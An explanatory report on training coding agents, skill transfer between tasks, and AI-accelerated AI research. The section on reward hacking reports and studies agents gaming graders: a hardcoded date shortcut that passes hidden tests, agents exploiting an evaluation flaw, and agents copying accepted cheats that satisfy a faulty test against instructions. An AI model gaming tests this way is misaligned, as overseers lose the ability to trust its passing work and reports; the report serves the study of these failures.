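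Some coding tools have collected more data than their users expected. In July 2026 a security researcher known as Cereblab told SpaceXAI's earlier command-line tool, also named Grok Build, to reply "OK" and open no files. The tool uploaded the whole repository anyway, including its history and keys the owner had deleted months earlier (CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026)). SpaceXAI stopped the uploads, and Musk promised to delete the data.

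In August, Cursor turned on a new service, Origin, by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it, according to *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor's staff also investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Neither incident shows that a company trained on data it had promised not to use.

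### Where the reward goes wrong

In the calendar example, a model could add a line that moves any event on 31 January to 28 February and leave every other month broken. If the hidden tests check only that date, this shortcut passes and gets the same +0.75 as a real repair, so training makes similar shortcuts more likely. The model can do this without seeing the tests, because it can easily guess that they use the example in the bug report.

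Barber and Denain's interviewees also mentioned models that search the web for a solution or find the fix in a later version of the repository. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* says that a task must be solvable by the intended path and no other, and that ruling out other paths is difficult.

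A grader can also reject good work. In one of Mechanize's examples, the task required the model to push its code to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed the code to the copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original repository and gave the attempt zero. If other attempts in the group passed, training would then discourage everything the model had done correctly. Auriel Wright, who works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, suggests in Latent Space that if the environment itself fails more than 5% of the time, the team should fix it before blaming the model.

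Code can pass sound tests and still be rejected. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the AI submissions that automatic graders accept. The rejected repairs weren't necessarily broken, since maintainers can turn down a repair that works, for instance because it duplicates existing code. But a model rewarded only for passing tests gets no reward for writing code that the next programmer can understand. Mechanize uses rubrics to try to reward this as well.

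Unclear requests are harder to deal with. Hidden tests have to be written for one interpretation of a task, so builders tend to describe tasks precisely. But real programmers often type a few words and expect the agent to work out the rest. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, imitates these short requests, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Mechanize sometimes includes a simulated colleague whom the model can question. A company still has to decide how much to reward the model for asking questions, and it can easily get this wrong, as Composer's excessive questions show.

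### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run many agents together, and agents can pick up cheats from each other's work. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems and uploaded every accepted solution to a shared library. According to the researchers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), one agent found a flaw in the evaluation system and others copied the trick from the library. Within 85 minutes of the start, the agents had "solved" every remaining problem.

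According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 9% of the agents cheated readily and 5% cheated after first refusing. Another 24% reported the cheating, and the remaining 62% never noticed it. These percentages come from a single run and could easily differ in another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. Some agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Some results from several of the experiments follow.

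| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

A single sentence could also cause agents to cheat without any example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and were not told this. Many training environments work roughly this way, but the experiment doesn't show that training caused the response.

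Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Evidently, a model can be good at coding without cheating. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated, perhaps because they could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. In one experiment with a single planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

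Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Vaid made it impossible to pass honestly and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these figures don't estimate how often coding agents cheat in everyday work. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents picked up the habit from what they read, not from training. It also carried over to other problems. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents exposed to an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%.

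Training could make such a habit permanent. Barber and Denain report that companies reuse successful attempts as examples for later training, and an accepted cheat looks like a success. Vaid didn't test whether this happens. A company that trains on its agents' accepted work would need to remove the cheats first. The reviewer caught 171 out of 172, which suggests that this is feasible, at least for cheats as obvious as these.

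## Do skills trained for products carry over to other tasks?

Training a model to build spreadsheets may also make it better at planning experiments, or it may only improve its spreadsheets. Transfer means that training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others it hasn't practised. If transfer is strong, product work is also research into general intelligence. If it is weak, companies have to pay to train each skill separately, and their models can become very useful without becoming much more general.

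### Patel's argument from office skills

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel challenges people who expect AGI soon and also welcome the growth of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He argues that people don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work, so if models will soon learn on the job as people do, teaching them Excel and web browsing in advance is pointless. If models won't soon be able to learn this way, then AGI is not close.

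Patel sees the same problem in robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for a lot of useful work. But no machine yet learns as quickly as a person, so companies have to go into a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that training on separate skills only has to produce a superhuman AI researcher, because a million copies of it could then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel compares this to a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve it.

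The second reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, costs less. Patel accepted this for common tools. But most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company, which no general training run can include, and Patel saw no efficient way for models to learn it.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030 but still calls GPT-6 narrow because it can solve famous open problems in mathematics yet can't edit Patel's videos.

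The 2025 argument leaves out a middle case, in which practice with three hundred office programs makes a model somewhat better at using the next one. Teaching skills in advance would then be worthwhile without being a sign that AGI is far off. Researchers have looked for this effect in both benchmark scores and training experiments.

### What benchmark scores have in common

New models usually improve on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, examines how far a single number can account for this. The analysis uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, but includes only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Most models lack scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

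It then applied principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on everything from science questions to repairing software. Filling in missing scores from similar models probably makes the benchmarks look slightly more correlated than they are.

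The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of operating a computer or working through a long task, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time.

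Epoch AI offers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that must each be improved separately. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers invest in all of them. The Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's investment in agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

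Comparisons between pairs of benchmarks show a similar pattern. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's score on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in other fields nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

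But these correlations depend heavily on the choice of models. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. The benchmarks' rankings might differ much more for models released within a few months of each other.

### A general factor, or just bigger models?

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that such a component explained 90% of the variance for 19 AI models on five benchmarks, and 77% with the steady improvement over time removed.

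Krakauer also compared periods on a set of four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance in scores for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 80% for seven models, and 64% for four models released after September 2024, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. Krakauer takes the decline as a sign that models are specialising. The last figure rests on far too few models, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even random scores for four models on four tests would put roughly 60% of the variance in the first component.

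The paper also reports that once the common factor is removed, the correlations between the five benchmarks are mostly negative and average −0.24. This is less significant than it looks, because the correlations would average about −1/4 whatever the models were like. The common factor weights the five scores almost equally, so what is left for each model has to add up to about zero. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting, namely competition mathematics with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming exercises.

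Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that the common factor has a more mundane source, because the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard of open models appeared to reflect mostly model size. People don't vary in anything comparable, so methods from psychology don't account for it. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it better than an earlier method that estimates abilities by applying principal component analysis to benchmark scores.

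If size explains the common factor, a larger pretraining run may well improve all skills at once, but that is not evidence that training a model to use Excel improves its other skills.

### Two unrelated skills with one budget

Correlations between scores can mislead. In an invented example, a company pays for training in coding and in slide design every year. Each year's budget adds 10 points to the coding score and 5 to the slides score. The two scores are perfectly correlated across years, even though neither skill helps the other.

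| Model | Coding | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | 30 | 35 |
| 2025 | 40 | 40 |
| 2026 | 50 | 45 |

The correlation is exactly 1, and the first component explains all the variance, although there is no transfer.

Comparing models from the same year doesn't solve the problem. If a poorer competitor's models started from the same scores and gained half as much each year, they would reach 35 in coding and 37.5 in slides by 2026, still behind the richer company's models on both. Removing the trend over time, as Krakauer did, would leave this difference in place.

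To tell which explanation is right, someone has to change the training for one skill and leave the other alone. Suppose the company stops paying for slide training in 2027 but keeps paying for coding training. If the skills are separate, coding rises to 60 and slides stay at 45. If a single ability drives both, slides rise too.

Epoch AI proposes a test that doesn't require access to a company's budget: find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure it hasn't leaked into training data, and check whether scores on it follow the general component. However, outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on. ARC-AGI-3 seems a good candidate, since nobody sells a product that plays unfamiliar games without instructions. But developers had six months to build similar games before GPT-6 Astra did well on it, so either better learning or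 direct training on such games could explain its success.

Researchers with open models can run the experiment directly. They train a model on one kind of task and test it on others.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open Chinese model, on only mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The researchers took the examples from a larger model and kept only those with correct results. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the right answer.

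| Test (score in %) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Hard science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

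Both copies improved at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions and answering ordinary questions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved at all of these tasks. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that skills transferred better in those trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation.

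A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less. It trains the model on answers the model already produces, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model. The researchers examined which words had become more likely in mathematical answers. In the copy trained by reinforcement learning, these were mainly words that connect steps, such as "But" and "So". In the copy trained by imitation, they also included many words that had nothing to do with the problem.

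The size of the transfer is harder to judge. Planning accounts for about two thirds of the gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. Scores on the other three rose by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 26.1 in mathematics. The model also had no post-training before the experiment. Its planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training in mathematics, which suggests that it partly just learned to answer in a form the test could score.

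A later study supports this suspicion. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems: Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been through post-training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not all of its other skills. The two models differ in more than their earlier training, so the experiment can't identify the cause, but it does show that success with one model doesn't reliably predict success with another.

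### Why the same training can help and harm

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with a theory. A model first picks a strategy, such as searching through every case or simplifying an equation, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick strategies that work on the training problems, both on those problems and on new ones that look similar.

For example, suppose that before training, a model would try strategy A on a new problem 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. Training then favours A and B equally on similar problems. In the idealised theory, long training eliminates C and keeps A and B in their old proportion, so the model would use A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. If the model carries out each strategy perfectly, its success rate rises from 50% to 62.5% when only A solves the new problem, and falls from 20% to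 zero when only C does.

The researchers compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Some of these strategies may be new to the model, while others may have been rare before training.

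They also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024. In these cases training had made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all. A customer would accept that result, but it doesn't make the model more general. On BoxNet, one of the exceptions and a task that Qwen had rarely managed, success on one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

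### From chat to mathematics

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on problems with checkable answers with training on open-ended chat requests. A model trained on chat requests, with a reward model judging its answers, became nearly as good at mathematics as one trained on mathematics. Training with an automatic checker helped much less with open-ended conversation, where improvement required a reward model and open-ended requests.

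This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, which improved little in science and reasoning in versions that relied heavily on user feedback. The experiments used small models (at most 8 billion weights), most of which had not been through post-training, so almost any sensible training might have brought out abilities they already had. They also used a published reward model rather than customers' votes. The finding is therefore more relevant to the first stages of post-training than to later updates of a finished chatbot.

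### Training on coding tasks

Commercial coding agents work for hours with tools, unlike a model that answers a single mathematics question. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open Chinese model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of requested checks that the finished code passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke any existing function covered by tests. Partial credit helps with hard tasks because the model can learn from a group of attempts even when none passes every check.

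| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to existing software | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | New features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, built over many hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

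The combined improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, though some individual results rest on only a few tasks. On SWE-Marathon, for example, the model solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. Two of the six tests used a harness that was not used in training, and the training tasks included nothing like SWE-Marathon's long projects. All the researchers worked at Surge AI, which supplies this kind of training material, so the company can also use the result to promote its products.

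The original model often came close on the tasks it failed. Its median failed attempt at DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case it built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it passed all 137. Another task was to write a program to decompress files, with no working program to compare it with. The trained model, which had never practised on compression tasks, first wrote a compressor so that it could make its own test files.

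Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new facts about programming. They chose their examples mainly from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples don't show how often it behaves this well.

Even within programming, whether skills carry over depends on the training tasks. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) notes that agents trained only to fix reported problems don't reliably get better at writing tests or building a library. It introduces simpler exercises that share features with real programming work, such as exploring a repository. A model trained on these exercises, but not on the final tasks, improved by 25.4% on a benchmark of repairs, 7.9% on one for writing tests and 5.1% on one for building libraries.

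### From office work to programming

A more demanding test is whether training on office work improves programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsers, none of them software engineering. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27.5% on 40 similar held-out tasks. It also rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 42 more repairs out of 731, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a gain of only two or three tasks.

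The model also approached the software repairs differently. It ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. It also repeated lookups less often. These habits are useful in any long job, which makes the transfer plausible.

But the office tasks may not explain all of the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. It may have learned some of Kimi's careful habits, which could have come from Kimi's own coding training. The researchers ran the process only once and did not test the two stages separately.

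A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), argues that the training helped the model use knowledge it already had from pretraining. The office tasks contained nothing about the repositories in the test, so the model can't have learned the answers there.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents transfer better to unfamiliar settings after training in environments that contain a lot of information and require complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agents saw also consistently helped. An uncluttered copy of a website with one button for each task may therefore be a poor investment, even for a company that only wants a dependable product.

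These results fall between Epoch AI's two worlds. Training on office work improved programming, but the gain on software repairs was a third of the gain on other office tasks. If a company has trained its model heavily on coding, forecasters should expect smaller improvements in other long computer tasks than in coding, and not much improvement in fields that need different strategies.

The experiments also do not refute Patel's main point, because they measured how well a model did on unfamiliar tasks right after training, and none measured how much practice it would need to master a new one. A model that checks its work more carefully is more useful in every office, but it may be no quicker to learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

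Methods can carry over even where skills don't. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer for translation, and first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple code. Both then proved useful in many other fields. Work on a coding product can therefore make the next skill easier to add.

### Better data or better models?

If post-training mostly helps a model use what it already knows, much of the model's breadth must come from pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, investigated what had improved pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for designing and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained small models, pairing recipes with texts from different years, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

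Switching from the text of 2019 to the text of 2025 reduced the computing power a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. Newer recipes reduced it less, by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they would reduce it by a factor of about 44.

This supports the contingent explanation less than it first appears to. Companies do have to collect or buy data, but researchers improved the newer collections by gathering text from much more of the internet and filtering out useless text more effectively, not by adding lessons in particular skills. A better filter can improve many abilities at once. However, some filters select text that raises a model's measured performance. If their makers used benchmarks like the ten in this study, part of the twelvefold gain came from preparing models for the test.

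The largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading commercial model takes. Patel and Han warn that the balance may differ for commercial models. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost everything. Many design changes also matter because they make very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models can't show. The study did not cover synthetic data, which companies use widely and which could be general or aimed at one skill.

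### GPT-6 designs proteins

Protein design is far from office work, and biologists usually use specialised models for it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented laboratory tests of proteins that the company's general-purpose models had designed with reasoning and code. One aim was to make small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

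According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of proteins for five targets. For one target, it suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes and building blocks. Specialised models then supplied the exact sequences and selected the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though the two figures don't come from a direct comparison.

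GPT-6 did better at redesigning parts of existing antibodies. In one experiment, 128 of 182 new sequences attached to their targets. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

A model sold mainly as an assistant and coding agent can thus do specialised scientific work, and its programming skill evidently helped. This counts towards definitions of general intelligence based on breadth. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because GPT-6 may have practised protein design in training. "Intrinsic" means only that it didn't call on a specialised biology model while designing. If OpenAI trained it on such problems, the result shows that one model can hold many deliberately trained skills. Comparing GPT-6 with a copy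 that had the same coding training but no practice in biology would show how much came from transfer.

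## Can better coding tools lead to general intelligence by automating AI research?

A coding agent could lead to general intelligence even if its skills never transferred beyond programming, because AI companies use it to build AI. Their researchers write code to test ideas, so a better agent lets them test more ideas each month, and they should find better ways of training models sooner. Such advances tend to improve many abilities at once, as the transformer did, including abilities unrelated to code. The argument depends on every one of these steps holding.

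The process would end in automated AI research, with AI systems designing, running and judging experiments. In 2025 Patel doubted that such systems would work out how to learn efficiently. But Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

### A loop that speeds up or fizzles out

Better models also help with the next round of research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to improve its models by a certain amount, and each such improvement makes its research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the third 7.7 months, so progress accelerates. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, the second takes 16 months and the third 21, so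 progress slows down even though AI helps at every step.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for both cases. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of its researchers write that some people apply the term to any feedback from better models to faster research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. The researchers, who helped write a paper on the economics of the loop, prefer to estimate how strong the feedback is. They are least certain how much a rise in ability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms (the 1.5 in the example).

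### What the agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

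Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. An agent may write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 80, and engineers now ask for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

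The company also tests its models on small pieces of research. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized commercial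 models.

Research also requires deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the staff. The rise over five months is better evidence of progress. Anthropic still considers its models far behind its staff at choosing goals.

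OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments because research has many other potential bottlenecks. A second instalment, published in November, described the agents' performance as still uneven.

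Both companies sell coding agents, so they have an interest in reporting that their own researchers benefit from them. But the spending on agents is real, and Patel notes that over the summer, the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers increased their agent use from around $1,000 a day to more than $7,000.

### How much research is eight times as much code?

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert Anthropic's code figure into research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half thinking, writing and discussing results. A standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, then gives their output as

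output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily coding and thinking can substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If extra code is nearly useless without extra thought, researchers will spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code would then have required AI to make coding enormously faster, which would also have freed many hours for thinking. If code can largely replace thought, researchers will code almost all day, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

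The formula's result is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In a METR experiment from early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, leaves about a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, and the formula then gives 2.1 instead of 2.8. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

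Researchers who work 2.5 times as fast don't make research 2.5 times as fast, because their experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With the same chips, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so eight times as much code less than doubles the pace of research. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April, quoted by Kwa, that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace.

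### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for the speed-up in how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It concluded that the company was probably improving them at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

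The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, proposes a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, which also fits the graph quite well. The difference between a single jump and faster growth matters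 for forecasts because a company can't count on a jump every year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will last. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

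METR's staff had seen the evidence, so their conclusion deserves more weight than the public graph could support, but only as much as one trusts their judgment. Mowshowitz observes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just saw what they expected to see.

### Is the right figure 1.9 or 1.4?

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two interpretations of the gap, with opposite implications.

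In an invented example, Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, which is 1.9 times as fast. The index for all developers together used to rise by 13.6 points a year and now also rises by 19, which is 1.4 times as fast. The answer can therefore depend on how fast models were really improving before October 2025.

The earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's progress. If its models were really improving by something like 13.6 points a year, the recent pace is less of a change than it looks, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. In that case, some of the competitors' earlier gains were improvements in test scores more than in ability, so 13.6 is inflated and 1.9 is the better figure.

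Competitors may also have sped up less than Anthropic. The lower figure would then be right for the industry and the higher one for Anthropic, and a forecaster would have to decide which to extrapolate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But most research computing goes to experiments and other development work, not to final training runs.

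Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling the labour makes research 3^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast, and tripling the chips makes it 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. Doing both triples the pace, with the chips accounting for nearly half of the gain. Tadepalli estimates that counting the additional chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%.

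One could argue that AI also deserves credit for the chips, since the company bought them to keep its faster researchers supplied. But chips cost money and take time to make, so this part of the acceleration can't grow as quickly as software can spread. The cost of chips also makes research depend on sales. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from coding tools, so these tools speed up research both by helping researchers write code and by bringing in money for the chips that run it.

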